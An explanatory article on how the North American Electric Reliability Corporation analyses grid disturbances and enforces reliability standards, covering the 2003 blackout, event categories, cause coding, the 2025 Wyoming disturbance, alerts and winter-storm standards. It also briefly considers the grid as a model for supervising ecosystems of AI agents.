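# How NERC learns from grid failures, and what a supervisor of AI agents could take from it

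## NERC's two duties of studying grid failures and enforcing rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that oversees the reliability of the bulk power system, which comprises the interconnected high-voltage grid and large power plants of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico, but not local distribution lines. NERC analyses disturbances on that system, publishes lessons from them, forecasts electricity shortfalls and reports on past performance. It also writes and enforces reliability standards, which are mandatory rules for the companies and agencies that own, operate or use the system. Its procedure for analysing disturbances is voluntary, so NERC learns most from companies that are frank about their own mistakes, but it can also penalise those companies.

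NERC has held both roles only since 2007. For nearly forty years before that, it could study failures and recommend remedies but could not make anyone adopt them. The change followed a blackout in August 2003 and came about partly because of how a grid works.

### How a grid stays in balance, and how it fails

Generation is the power that plants feed into the grid at a given moment, and load is the power that customers take out. Both are rates, measured in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, about what several hundred American homes draw together. Generation and load must match almost exactly, because the wires store nothing and batteries still cover only a small part of demand.

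North American grids run on alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second. The frequency drops when load exceeds generation, because the spinning generators slow down, and rises when generation exceeds load. Large swings can damage turbine blades, so when frequency falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers, causing a small blackout to protect everyone else.

Operators also have little control over the route that power takes. It spreads over every available path between generators and customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Suppose three identical lines together carry 900 megawatts into a city, 300 on each, and each can safely carry 400. If one line fails, its share moves at once to the other two, which now carry 450 each and overheat. If a second line then fails, the last one carries all 900. Had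 the operator held the total to 800, the two lines left after the first failure would each have carried 400, exactly their limit. The central rule of grid operation, called "N minus 1", therefore requires operators to run the system at all times so that it can survive the loss of its most important single line or generator. After such a loss, the rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to get the system ready for the next one.

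Overload can take a power line out of service in two ways. First, a hot line stretches and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, the current jumps across in a short circuit. Second, overload can trigger the line's protective relays, devices at each end that measure voltage and current and open a circuit breaker when something is wrong. A common type divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, and disconnects the line if the result is too low. A short circuit lowers the impedance because it produces low voltage and high current, but severe overload during a disturbance can produce the same readings on a sound line. When the relay disconnects that line, its power moves to neighbouring lines, whose relays may then disconnect them too, in what is called a cascade. Every relay may be protecting its own line as its owner intended, yet together they black out a region.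 People cannot stop a cascade once it has started, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

### From the 1965 blackout to the 2003 blackout

In November 1965, a relay opened one of five lines carrying power from a plant in Ontario towards Toronto. The other four tripped in quick succession, and the cascade cut off power to about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States. The electricity industry responded in 1968 by setting up NERC as a voluntary council. NERC wrote operating policies and relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get companies to follow them. By 2003, ten regional councils, whose members came from the industry, were funding it.

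Voluntary standards suited an industry of local monopolies better than the competitive one that followed. As governments opened electricity to competition, many areas separated ownership of power plants from operation of the transmission lines, and more kinds of companies came to depend on one another's conduct. Draft bills for mandatory standards were circulating in Washington by 1998, but none had become law by the time of the Northeast blackout on August 14, 2003.

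The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the territory of a utility called FirstEnergy. Its control-room alarm system failed shortly after 2 p.m., and its operators did not realize what they were missing. Starting at 3:05 p.m., three of its major transmission lines failed because trees had grown too close to them. A crew was clearing vegetation only three spans away from where one of the lines touched a tree. The power from these lines shifted to others, and at 4:05:57 p.m. an overloaded fourth line, Sammis-Star, tripped. FirstEnergy had been assuming that Sammis-Star could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes (the unit engineers use to rate such lines) in both normal use and emergencies. Its neighbour and the regional coordinators had been using 950 for normal use and 1,076 for emergencies. The Task Force could not establish when or why the figures had diverged.

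Once the Sammis-Star line tripped, the cascade could no longer be stopped. Over the next five minutes, many key lines tripped because relays that their owners had set to act as a distant backup responded to overload as though it were a short circuit. Within about seven minutes of the Sammis-Star trip, the cascade had spread from Ohio through Michigan, Ontario and New York. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. The blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, and some parts of the United States waited four days for power to return. Estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

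The Task Force, which the two governments set up the next day, sorted the causes of the Ohio phase into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional council had not understood how weak the system around Cleveland and Akron was, particularly in its ability to hold up voltage.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that conditions were deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy had not kept trees away from its lines.
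- The regional coordinators, whose job was to watch a wide area and warn individual operators, did not give effective help. FirstEnergy's coordinator lacked live data on a line belonging to another utility, and so noticed the problem late.

NERC identified seven violations of its policies in these events but could not fine anyone for them. A company that failed a NERC audit did not have to correct the fault.

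NERC lacked more than the power to impose penalties. The Task Force wrote only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout, and several of its findings concern the rules themselves. NERC's policies set no requirements for managing vegetation, so even with full enforcement powers it would have had trouble building a case about the trees. Other policies were vague enough for FirstEnergy to interpret them as allowing its inadequate practices. The industry had known about some of this vagueness and had been slow to fix it. NERC also had no effective way of tracking whether anyone carried out the recommendations in its earlier disturbance reports. It was therefore weak at learning as well as enforcement, because after decades of studying failures it could not say whether the studies had changed anything.

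The Task Force made 46 recommendations, the first of which was to make standards mandatory and enforceable. It also called for a standing framework for investigating future blackouts and for funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw. It said that operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines to save the rest of the system should be protected from liability and retaliation.

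### The law of 2005 and the first enforceable standards

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section, codified as *Electric reliability* (2014), allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one "electric reliability organization". FERC, the US agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, certified NERC in July 2006. NERC did not become a government agency, as a note to the statute specifies.

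Most of section 215 concerns rules. NERC proposes a reliability standard, and FERC approves it or sends it back. The standards are meant to ensure what the statute defines as reliable operation, in which a sudden disturbance or unexpected equipment failure does not lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade. This definition does not cover ordinary local outages. If NERC finds, after notice and the chance of a hearing, that a company has violated a standard, it may impose a penalty and must file the record with FERC. The penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing, and FERC may uphold, change or cancel it. FERC can also penalise a company without waiting for NERC. The 2005 Act provided for civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and FERC's guidance on reliability enforcement repeats the statute's requirement that a penalty bear "a reasonable relation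 to the seriousness of the violation".

The statute sets out the duty to study in a single sentence, which requires NERC to periodically assess the reliability and adequacy of North America's bulk power system. This duty is broader than the power to punish. It covers the whole continent, whereas FERC's jurisdiction stops at the US border. It also covers adequacy, meaning whether there is enough generation and transmission to meet demand. NERC can warn of a shortage, but the statute bars both NERC and FERC from ordering anyone to build more.

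Section 215 does not mention the analysis of individual disturbances, and it does not protect a company that tells NERC what went wrong. The closest provision requires penalties to take into account the company's efforts to remedy the violation in good time, which rewards prompt repair but does not protect a candid account. Congress thus gave one body the jobs of studying failures and enforcing rules, and left NERC and FERC to work out how to combine them.

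Enforcement began before the standards were finished. FERC approved 83 standards in 2007 and left another 24 pending until it had more information. As FERC (2007) recalled in a later order that year, it had judged that much work remained and had required significant improvements to 56 of the 83, partly to address the findings on the 2003 blackout. All 83 still became enforceable in June 2007 because FERC thought imperfect binding rules were better than a longer wait. By September 2010, when FERC reviewed NERC's first three years in the role, there were 95 enforceable standards and more than 1,800 registered entities, the companies and agencies that must follow them. NERC already planned to clear a backlog of violations and encourage companies to report their own. In comments on the same proceedings, a council of grid operators asked for a discussion of how event analysis differs from compliance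 enforcement.

### Who does what

| Body | Part in the rules | Part in studying the grid |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Approves standards or returns them; reviews penalties and can impose its own | Reviews NERC's performance every five years |
| NERC | Writes standards; oversees enforcement and files penalties with FERC | Assesses reliability and adequacy; publishes lessons and reports |
| Six regional entities | Monitor compliance and enforce standards in their regions | Analyse events in their regions |
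| Registered entities | Must comply, and may face penalties | Supply data and accounts of events |

NERC, the body closest to the industry, drafts the standards, and FERC, a public agency, has the final say on each one. The statute requires FERC to return a defective draft to NERC for further work and to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. In July 2026 it directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar users, as Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*.

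NERC in turn delegates much of the daily work to six regional entities, each under an agreement that FERC must approve. NERC's *Five-Year Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessment Report* (2024) lists them as the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC, Texas RE and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. Like NERC, the regional entities both analyse events and enforce standards, so a utility that explains a disturbance to its regional entity is talking to an organisation that also polices it.

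NERC used to get its money from voluntary councils, but Section 215 now requires it to spread its charges fairly among the end users of electricity. FERC approves the budgets each year. MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026), for example, proposed to collect $26.7 million from the companies that supply customers in its region. A utility that dislikes a finding cannot withhold its dues in response, which addresses one of the Task Force's main complaints about the old NERC.

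### Why the grid is a candidate model for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions, such as using software, spending money or messaging other agents. An agent ecosystem is a large population of such agents, run by different parties and able to affect one another. An ecosystem supervisor would be a body responsible for the stability of the whole ecosystem rather than any single agent. The grid is a possible model because it has many owners, and a failure in one owner's equipment can affect the others. The U.S. Code defines an interconnection as an area whose components are synchronized so that the failure of one may impair other operators' ability to keep their own facilities reliable. In 2003, a careful utility could therefore lose power because of events in Ohio that it could not see, and relays that worked as designed helped spread the damage. Agents that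 each follow sensible instructions could conceivably do something similar, for example if thousands of them withdrew from the same service at the first sign of trouble. The two systems are alike in their divided ownership and shared consequences, but they differ in their physics. A grid engineer can calculate where power will go when a line fails, while a supervisor of agents would have no equivalent of impedance for making such calculations.

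## What counts as a grid event and how its causes are analysed

Lines and generators on the bulk power system fail all the time, but most of these failures do no harm because of the N minus 1 rule. NERC therefore has to pick out the failures worth studying, which it calls events. MRO's *Event Analysis*, a web page from the Midwest regional entity, describes an event as an unexpected disturbance that causes a loss of generation, or a loss of load to a certain number of customers. NERC's own criteria also cover failures that interrupt no power, such as a control room being unable to monitor its lines for half an hour.

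### Mandatory notification and voluntary analysis

A company that suffers a serious disturbance has to report it quickly, and NERC then invites the company to study it at length.

The quick report is mandatory under a reliability standard called EOP-004, which requires companies to notify NERC of certain events. The US Department of Energy collects similar notices on its Form OE-417 for its national security and energy management work. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a page from another regional entity, gives the deadline for both as 24 hours or the end of the company's next business day, whichever is later. The two forms overlap so much that NERC accepts OE-417 in place of its own. Companies are audited on EOP-004, as they are on any reliability standard. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-004-4* requires them to keep every version of their reporting plan since the last audit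 and evidence that they filed the required reports.

The long study is the event analysis process. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) describes notification as "mandatory, immediate, and brief" and the analysis as "intentional, analytic, methodic, and detailed". A notification tells other organisations that something has happened, while the analysis tries to establish what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. On its *Event Analysis* web page, NERC says it wants the programme to reward "aggressive self-critical review", which is difficult for companies because they are writing to their own regulator.

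In practice, filing the mandatory form often leads to the voluntary study. In the western grid, a company files one of the two forms, and the regional entity then holds a planning meeting with it (Wahlstrom 2024, *Event And Performance Analysis Subcommittee*). ReliabilityFirst likewise contacts any company that files and encourages it to take part. The study is not entirely voluntary, because federal regulations require owners, operators and users of the grid to provide data on request, even if they decline to explain what happened.

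### Five categories and a sixth for everything else

The event analysis process sorts events by their effect on the grid. NERC has since replaced version 4.0 of the process with version 5.0. Version 4.0, which took effect in January 2020, has five categories with fixed thresholds, and a category 0 for anything that meets none of them. Several thresholds concern islands, which are parts of the grid that have separated from the rest and are running on their own generators. Others concern firm load, the demand that a utility has undertaken to serve without interruption. The main thresholds are these:

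| Category | Power lost | Size of island | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below every threshold | Below every threshold | Anything else a company chooses to report |
| 1 | 500–1,999 MW from the outage of a whole station of three or more generators | 100–999 MW | Unexpected outage of three or more major facilities in one disturbance; a control centre's loss of monitoring or control for 30 minutes or more |
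| 2 | 300 MW or more of firm load, for more than 15 minutes | 1,000–4,999 MW | Voltage at least 10% away from normal for 15 minutes or more in an emergency; loss of all outside power to a nuclear plant; loss of all voice communication at a control centre for 30 minutes or more |
| 3 | 2,000–5,000 MW of load or generation | 5,000–10,000 MW | Separation of Florida from the eastern grid without loss of load |
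| 4 | 5,001–9,999 MW of load or generation | More than 10,000 MW | None |
| 5 | 10,000 MW or more of load or generation | None | None |

When an event fits several categories, the highest applies. The blackout of August 2003 was more than six times the size needed for category 5. FirstEnergy's alarm failure that afternoon would probably have qualified for category 1 even without a blackout, although a company has to notice such a failure before it can categorise it.

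Suppose a fire in a substation unexpectedly takes out three transmission lines and cuts off 350 megawatts of firm load for 40 minutes. The loss of three lines meets a threshold for category 1 and the lost load meets one for category 2, so the event counts as category 2.

Suppose a software update freezes the screens in a control room for 45 minutes. The operators have to make decisions without knowing which lines are in service, but no customer loses power. This is a category 1 event. If the same fault had frozen the screens for only 25 minutes, it would have met no threshold.

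In the last case, a crew is about to take a line out of service for maintenance when an operator at a neighbouring utility calls to say that a parallel line is already out. The two companies check and find that the switching would overload the remaining lines and could start a cascade, so the crew stands down. This near miss meets no threshold because nothing tripped and nobody lost power. If the company reports it anyway, it goes into category 0.

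Near misses like this one could teach as much as many category 1 events, but NERC's process does little to collect or analyse them. According to a presentation by WECC, the regional entity for the West, its staff learn of events from the mandatory forms, a daily NERC report, direct contact with companies and tools that monitor the system. A cancelled switching operation would not show up in most of these, so WECC would hear of it only if the company chose to call. NERC encourages such calls, and it lets companies use its brief report form for events that do not qualify and share a useful lesson without formal analysis. But no deadline or form prompts companies to report a near miss, and WECC simply logs a category 0 event and closes it. The number of near misses recorded therefore depends mainly on how willing companies are to report them, so NERC could not use it to estimate how often the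 grid comes close to failing.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries mostly connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current. A disturbance can make many of these plants cut their output at once, even though none is broken. Version 4.0 of the voluntary process counted such a loss of 500 megawatts or more as a category 1 event, but the mandatory standard had no threshold designed for it. NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2024) reports about 11 of these events between January 2020 and June 2023. The team drafting a new version of the standard cited that figure, roughly three a year, as evidence that a 500-megawatt threshold would not produce too many reports.

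The final version of the standard sets a separate threshold for each interconnection and adds up losses over a 30-second period after a disturbance. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, traces the standard from a NERC committee's endorsement in December 2022 to adoption by NERC's board in June 2026. FERC has since approved it, the American Public Power Association reported. By then, the voluntary process had been collecting cases for six years.

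Its own threshold may also change, as *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reported that it was still 500 megawatts but up for review during the year. Demand is becoming harder to classify too. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand in the territory of the utility Dominion dropped off the grid after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared as expected. That is well above the 2,000 megawatts for category 3, but it qualifies only if customers disconnecting themselves counts as an unintended loss of load.

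### Six steps from first report to closure

The company that had the event first proposes a category and notifies its regional entity. WECC's staff sometimes hear of a possible event before they are notified, and contact the company to ask for details and remind it of the deadlines. If the disturbance crossed regional boundaries, NERC and the regional entities agree which of them will lead. After a storm, NERC wants companies to concentrate on restoring power. For weather events in category 3 and above, the regional entity and the companies later work out whether they would learn anything from further analysis.

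The second step is a planning meeting or call, if the regional entity or NERC thinks one is necessary. Participants confirm the event's category and decide how deep the analysis should go. The category is only a guide to depth, because a small event may deserve close study if much can be learned from it. Participants also divide up the work, set dates and identify confidential information. For events in category 3 or higher, the regional entity can send a formal notice telling companies to preserve their data.

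In the third step, the company writes a brief report, which the process calls for after every event in categories 1 to 5. WECC expects a draft within 10 days of the event and a final version within 20. WECC's experts review the draft, ask the company questions and discuss current grid events at a weekly meeting. A subcommittee with members from the industry reviews events monthly. WECC then posts the final report to NERC's event database, where its audit staff can also read it.

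The fourth step, for events in category 3 and above and for smaller ones if the regional entity asks, is a fuller event analysis report. It gives the detailed sequence of events, their causes and the corrective actions. One company may write it, or several together, or members of a team chosen at the planning meeting. It goes to the regional entity for review and then to NERC. NERC's *Attributes of a Quality Event Analysis Report* (2015) asks writers to explain what each chart shows and to include diagrams of relevant equipment, even if it falls outside the part of the grid that NERC normally covers. NERC sets target dates for these reports, and the regional entity can extend them case by case. NERC's chief executive can decide that an event warrants analysis by NERC itself.

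The fifth step turns whatever is useful to other companies into a short published lesson. In the sixth, NERC and the regional entity evaluate the reports and close the event, and the regional entity notifies the company.

So the company whose equipment or staff were involved does most of the writing. It knows its own system best and can reach its logs and operators within days. It may also have reasons to stop asking questions early, since tracing the event to a failed part is less awkward than tracing it to its own management. WECC describes its role as third-party review, which can correct for this only as far as WECC's experts know what to ask.

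### How a cause becomes a code

A written account explains one event, so NERC uses cause codes to count causes and compare hundreds of events. The codes form a tree, whose broadest categories include design and engineering, equipment and material, individual human performance, management and organisation, communication, and training. Each category divides into narrower groups and then into specific causes. For example, management and organisation includes a group for how a company handles change, which contains a code for failing to assess the risks of a change before making it.

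In WECC's version of the procedure, at least three experts study the event separately, and each submits proposed codes before any discussion. They then review the event together, compare their proposals and send a final report to the company. Collecting the codes first keeps the most senior or confident expert from deciding them at the outset, and shows how far the experts disagree. NERC and WECC also meet with the company to discuss the codes. The report carries a notice barring its use in compliance monitoring or enforcement, and WECC does not pass it to the staff who do that work.

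NERC's Event Analysis Subcommittee looks for trends in the accumulated codes. A trend may lead NERC to send the industry an alert or support a change to a standard. One failed control system, for instance, might be bad luck. But if ten utilities report the same failure, a pattern none of them could have found in its own records, there is reason to suspect the supplier's software.

### A worked example from Wyoming

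*November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), which WECC wrote with NERC, shows how an analysis moves from the sequence of events to their causes. Wyoming produces about 12 times as much energy as it uses and exports the rest over long high-voltage lines. Two 500-kilovolt lines from the Aeolus substation carry much of the output of the region's wind farms and other power plants. The utility PacifiCorp planned to take one of these lines out of service at 8 a.m. on November 13, 2025, so that crews could switch equipment connected to it. Seven smaller lines in the region were already out for maintenance. PacifiCorp and two reliability coordinators, which oversee neighbouring parts of the western grid, had run studies for the day and found no problem.

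A crew could not reach one of the substations until noon, so PacifiCorp postponed the work. During the morning the wind picked up, and more power flowed over both Aeolus lines. The new time also made the outage likely to overlap with maintenance on another company's equipment. The two coordinators had agreed to avoid this, and now had to work out what the overlap would require. One of them had run studies in which it loaded a nearby line to as much as 130% of its limit.

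PacifiCorp had an automatic scheme to protect against the loss of either Aeolus line by disconnecting wind farms. Before the switching, PacifiCorp followed its normal practice of raising the level at which the scheme would act, so that the work would not trigger it by accident. It also checked a program that uses live data to simulate the failure of each piece of equipment in turn and identify any failures the grid could not withstand. The program showed no violations. PacifiCorp did not know that the program's alarms were off, or that incorrect settings were masking its results.

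At 12:43 p.m. PacifiCorp took the line out. Its power shifted to the other Aeolus line, where the voltage collapsed to 138 kilovolts, and protective relays tripped that line within 0.4 seconds. Within six seconds a section of the grid had separated from the rest and collapsed. The automatic scheme disconnected no wind farms because its setting had been raised. No operator had time to act. The western grid lost more than 4,800 megawatts of generation. About 250,000 customers in Wyoming, South Dakota and neighbouring states lost power, some for nine and a half hours.

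This was a category 3 event under the version 4.0 thresholds, about 200 megawatts short of category 4. The analysis came out on June 8, 2026, almost seven months after the blackout. It lists six "key contributors", which WECC and NERC sorted under personnel, processes and tools, and names none as the root cause. The table shows where four of the six might go in NERC's tree of codes. The right-hand column is an illustration and does not record NERC's own coding.

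| Finding by WECC and NERC | Their heading | Plausible family of cause codes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators and line operators did not share a clear understanding of the outage, including the state of the automatic scheme | Personnel | Communication |
| Problems with the simulation program persisted for want of a full repair, and staff used workarounds | Processes | Management and organisation |
| Coordinators and line operators modelled the automatic scheme differently | Tools | Design and engineering, or communication |
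| One company's program had wrong settings and no low-voltage alarms | Tools | Equipment and material, or management and organisation |

The last row shows how much the choice of cause depends on judgement. An expert who asks why the program gave no warning will find a fault in its settings, while one who goes on to ask why nobody had noticed the fault will find a failure to check the program. Both answers are correct, but they belong to different families and would add to different totals.

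### How many events there are, and of what kind

Severe events are rare. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts two category 3 events unrelated to weather from 2020 to 2024, one in 2022 and one in 2024. The 2022 event occurred near Odessa, Texas, where solar farms and conventional plants together lost 2,555 megawatts, according to NERC's *Quick Reference Guide*. In the West, there is typically less than one event of category 2 or higher a year, according to WECC's dashboard for the end of 2025.

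These numbers are too small to show a trend in causes. Evidence of a trend has to come mainly from category 1, where events are more common but are usually described only in a brief report that the company finishes within weeks. The counts also depend on what companies choose to enter in NERC's database. NERC will learn of a blackout the size of Wyoming's even if no company enters it, but it may not learn of a control room freeze that nobody outside the building noticed. A rise in the count of such freezes could mean that there were more failures or that companies had become more willing to report them.

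NERC's staff have also used the database to study how people and organisations contribute to events. NERC's *RSTC Agenda June 11 2024* (2024) includes a briefing on this by Ed Ruck, a staff member, to the technical committee that oversees much of this work. Individual and organisational causes need different remedies. If an operator misreads a display, the company might retrain the operator or redesign the display. If the operator correctly follows a bad procedure, retraining will only make operators follow it more reliably. In the Wyoming analysis, only one of the six key contributors came under personnel, and even that one concerned how organisations shared information. Two came under processes and three under tools.

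### The dispute over root causes

NERC's process document says that finding an event's root cause explains why it happened. The term suggests that a single cause lies beneath the others, and that removing it would have prevented the event. Many safety researchers reject this idea. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that analysts who trace a chain of events backwards stop at a largely arbitrary point. They tend to stop at a broken part or a mistaken operator, because such causes are familiar and seem easy to fix. Yet an accident can happen when every part works as designed, if the parts interact in a way nobody planned for. Leveson wants investigators to ask why managers, designers, procedures and regulators together failed to keep the system within safe limits.

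Sidney Dekker, who writes on accidents in aviation and other fields, similarly argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that an operator's actions usually made sense given what the operator could see at the time. Investigators know the outcome, so they easily mistake a reasonable action for an obvious blunder. Dekker thinks an investigation should start with human error, because the error itself needs explaining.

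The events in Wyoming fit this criticism well. If NERC had recorded the disabled alarms as the root cause, PacifiCorp would have turned them on. Working alarms alone might have prevented the blackout, but turning them on would not have changed the habit of working around a faulty program, which had already led operators to distrust its results for that part of the grid and might have led them to distrust the alarms too. NERC could instead have blamed the automatic scheme's raised setting, but the staff who raised it were following PacifiCorp's practice, which was sensibly meant to keep the scheme from going off by accident during switching and disconnecting wind farms unnecessarily. Neither explanation would account for why coordinators and line operators had modelled the scheme differently. That problem involved more than one company, so a company reviewing its own conduct would have been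 least likely to find it.

Defenders of root-cause analysis can answer that every investigation has to stop somewhere, and that a good place is a cause someone has the power to remove. PacifiCorp can correct a program's settings quickly, but if an investigation concludes that responsibility for the western grid is too fragmented, the companies may all agree without any of them acting. Defenders can add that trends are visible only when analysts give similar causes the same label, which requires some simplification. NERC's process is also less crude than the term "root cause" suggests. NERC asks for causal factors, in the plural, in the fuller reports, its codes include a family for management and organisation, and the Wyoming analysis did not identify a single root cause.

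This defence is strongest for small events inside one company. If a control room loses its screens because of a faulty update, a brief report and a code or two will probably contain most of what other utilities need to know, and a seven-month inquiry into the company's management would be a poor use of experts. The defence is weaker for disturbances that involve several companies, because the codes describe causes one at a time and the trouble may lie in how the causes combined. In Wyoming, the raised setting was dangerous largely because the program that should have revealed the danger was not working properly. A list of codes would record both problems but not that each made the other worse.

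Leveson's point about stopping also applies to the totals, where it is harder to rebut. How far back an analysis goes depends partly on how much time the analysts have. A company with 20 days to finish a brief report is likely to find the part that failed or the person who pressed the wrong button, while a team with seven months is more likely to reach the procedures and decisions behind them. If most coded events have had only a brief report, the totals will tend to understate organisational causes, even if every code is accurate. NERC could measure this bias by investigating a random sample of closed category 1 events as thoroughly as it did Wyoming and counting how many codes changed.

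## Lessons learned, alerts and whether utilities act on them

Finding out why one company's control room failed helps other companies only if they hear about it and change something. NERC has two ways of reaching them without making a rule. It publishes lessons learned, which are short documents that describe a problem and its remedy without confidential details, and it sends alerts directly to registered entities. Neither requires a company to change its equipment or practices.

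### How a lesson gets written

The company that had the event usually writes the first draft of a lesson. Its regional entity and NERC check the engineering and remove anything that would identify the company, expose a security weakness or name a supplier. NERC then posts the lesson on its website. According to NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, a good lesson shows how the actual outcome differed from the desired one, and gives the sequence of events where that makes the account clearer. NERC published six lessons in 2023 and at least twelve in 2022. The collection starts in 2010, so if those years are typical, it holds between 100 and 200 lessons.

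One lesson from September 2022 concerns an antivirus program that froze the servers running a company's control-room software. The company's tests had missed the flaw because its test servers handled far less file traffic than the live ones. Any utility can apply this lesson at little cost by making its test servers as busy as its live ones.

Removing suppliers' names makes some lessons harder to use. In August 2022 NERC reported that several companies had lost their control-room software while loading a new database, and that all of them had the same vendor. A utility reading the summary cannot tell whether it runs the same product and has to ask its supplier. The anonymity presumably makes companies more willing to contribute, and it saves NERC from accusing a manufacturer based on a few cases.

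Companies do not have to read, reply to or act on a lesson, although auditors sometimes take an interest in whether they did. NERC therefore knows how many lessons it has published but not how many companies changed anything as a result. The task force on the 2003 blackout criticised the old NERC for much the same gap.

### Three levels of alert

Alerts partly close that gap, because the two higher levels require an answer. NERC issues them under Rule 810 of its Rules of Procedure.

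| Notice | NERC's name for it | Must the company reply? | Who approves it? | Penalty for not doing what it sets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 alert | Industry advisory | No | NERC staff | None |
| Level 2 alert | Recommendation to industry | Yes | NERC staff | None |
| Level 3 alert | Essential action | Yes | NERC's board | None |
| Reliability standard | Mandatory requirement | Must comply and keep evidence | NERC's board, then FERC | Yes |

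Even "essential" actions are only advice. NERC's most recent Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), concerns data centres and states that companies will face no penalty for failing to take its actions. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that reading. But two months after the alert, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) said, less carefully, that companies "must implement" the same actions.

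Companies must acknowledge the alert, usually within days, and report by a deadline on what they have done or plan to do. NERC combines the answers and sends FERC an anonymised report. A company that does not intend to act has to explain this in writing to the body that audits it, which puts some pressure on it even without a penalty. If a company neglects a recommended practice that a standard already requires, NERC can still penalise it under the standard.

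The main advantage of an alert is speed. NERC's board voted for the data-centre alert on April 16, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), and NERC issued it 18 days later. By contrast, the standard on reporting sudden losses of solar and wind output took three and a half years to go from a committee's endorsement to the board's adoption. NERC had issued only two Level 3 alerts before, one on cold weather in May 2023 and one on solar, wind and battery plants in May 2025. Each of the three followed years of milder advice on its subject, so they are a fair test of what advice can achieve.

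### Cold weather, from 2011 to 2026

In early February 2011, cold shut down or limited 210 generating units in Texas. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut off 4,000 megawatts of demand, and about 4.4 million customers across the Southwest lost power at some point. Many of the causes were ordinary. For example, water froze in sensing lines, the narrow pipes that carry pressure readings to a plant's controls, and the false readings shut the plant down.

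NERC received 55 proposed lessons from the freeze and merged them into 22. In a joint report, FERC and NERC staff observed that Texas regulators had given power plants similar advice after a freeze in December 1989. That advice was voluntary, and many companies had stopped following it over the years.

The same thing happened again in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. ERCOT averaged 34,000 megawatts of generator outages, nearly half of its record winter demand at the time, for more than two days. Operators in Texas and neighbouring states cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the most in US history, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* attributes 44.2% of the generator failures to freezing and 31.4% to fuel problems. About four in five of the freezing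 failures happened at temperatures the owners had said their plants could withstand.

Winter Storm Elliott followed in December 2022, mainly in the East. Power Magazine counted 1,702 generating units that failed, lost output or did not start. Operators in the Southeast cut off 5,400 megawatts of demand. NAES's *FERC, NERC Release Final Report on Lessons from Winter Storm Elliott*, a summary by a power plant operator, notes that earlier reports had repeatedly found the same three causes: freezing, fuel problems, and mechanical or electrical faults that become more common as the temperature falls.

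No federal standard on preparing generators for winter was in force during either storm, though FERC and NERC staff had called for one after a cold snap in 2018. A requirement that each generator have a written cold-weather plan took effect in April 2023, and a month later NERC issued its first Level 3 alert, asking owners to prepare for the next winter. A more demanding standard, EOP-012, took effect in October 2024. It requires owners to work out how cold their sites can get and to protect their plants down to that temperature, roughly the level that hourly winter readings since 2000 have fallen below only 0.2% of the time. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* describes the current version, in force since October 2025, which covers 1,314 owners in the United States and gives them up to 48 months to install new freeze protection. This version also removes some vague wording about cost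 from the grounds on which an owner can declare that it cannot comply.

Results have improved since Elliott, as figures from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) show.

| Storms | Length | Most generation lost to unplanned outages at one time | Demand that operators cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 13 days | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 6 days | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
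| Four storms, January 2025 | 22 days | 71,022 MW | None |

In September 2026, FERC and NERC published their review of Winter Storms Fern and Gianna, which struck early that year. They found outages comparable in size to those of January 2025 and an improvement on storms before 2025. The headline of Howland (2026), *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, overstates these findings because it doesn't mention that the improvement is only over the storms before 2025. FERC and NERC credited the improvement to past recommendations, the new standards, earlier scheduling of power plants and federal emergency orders.

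It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from preparation, mainly because the weather was different. In Texas, peak outages fell by 59% between Uri and January 2025, but the average weather station there spent 6.4 consecutive days at or below freezing during Uri and only 1.7 during the worst of the 2025 storms. In the eastern grid, peak outages were 37% lower than during Elliott, but the average 12-hour temperature drop in the Southeast also shrank, from 35 degrees Fahrenheit to 18. FERC and NERC acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. Outages do not rise linearly with cold, so the fall in outages cannot be compared directly with the change in weather, but the milder weather could account for much of the gain.

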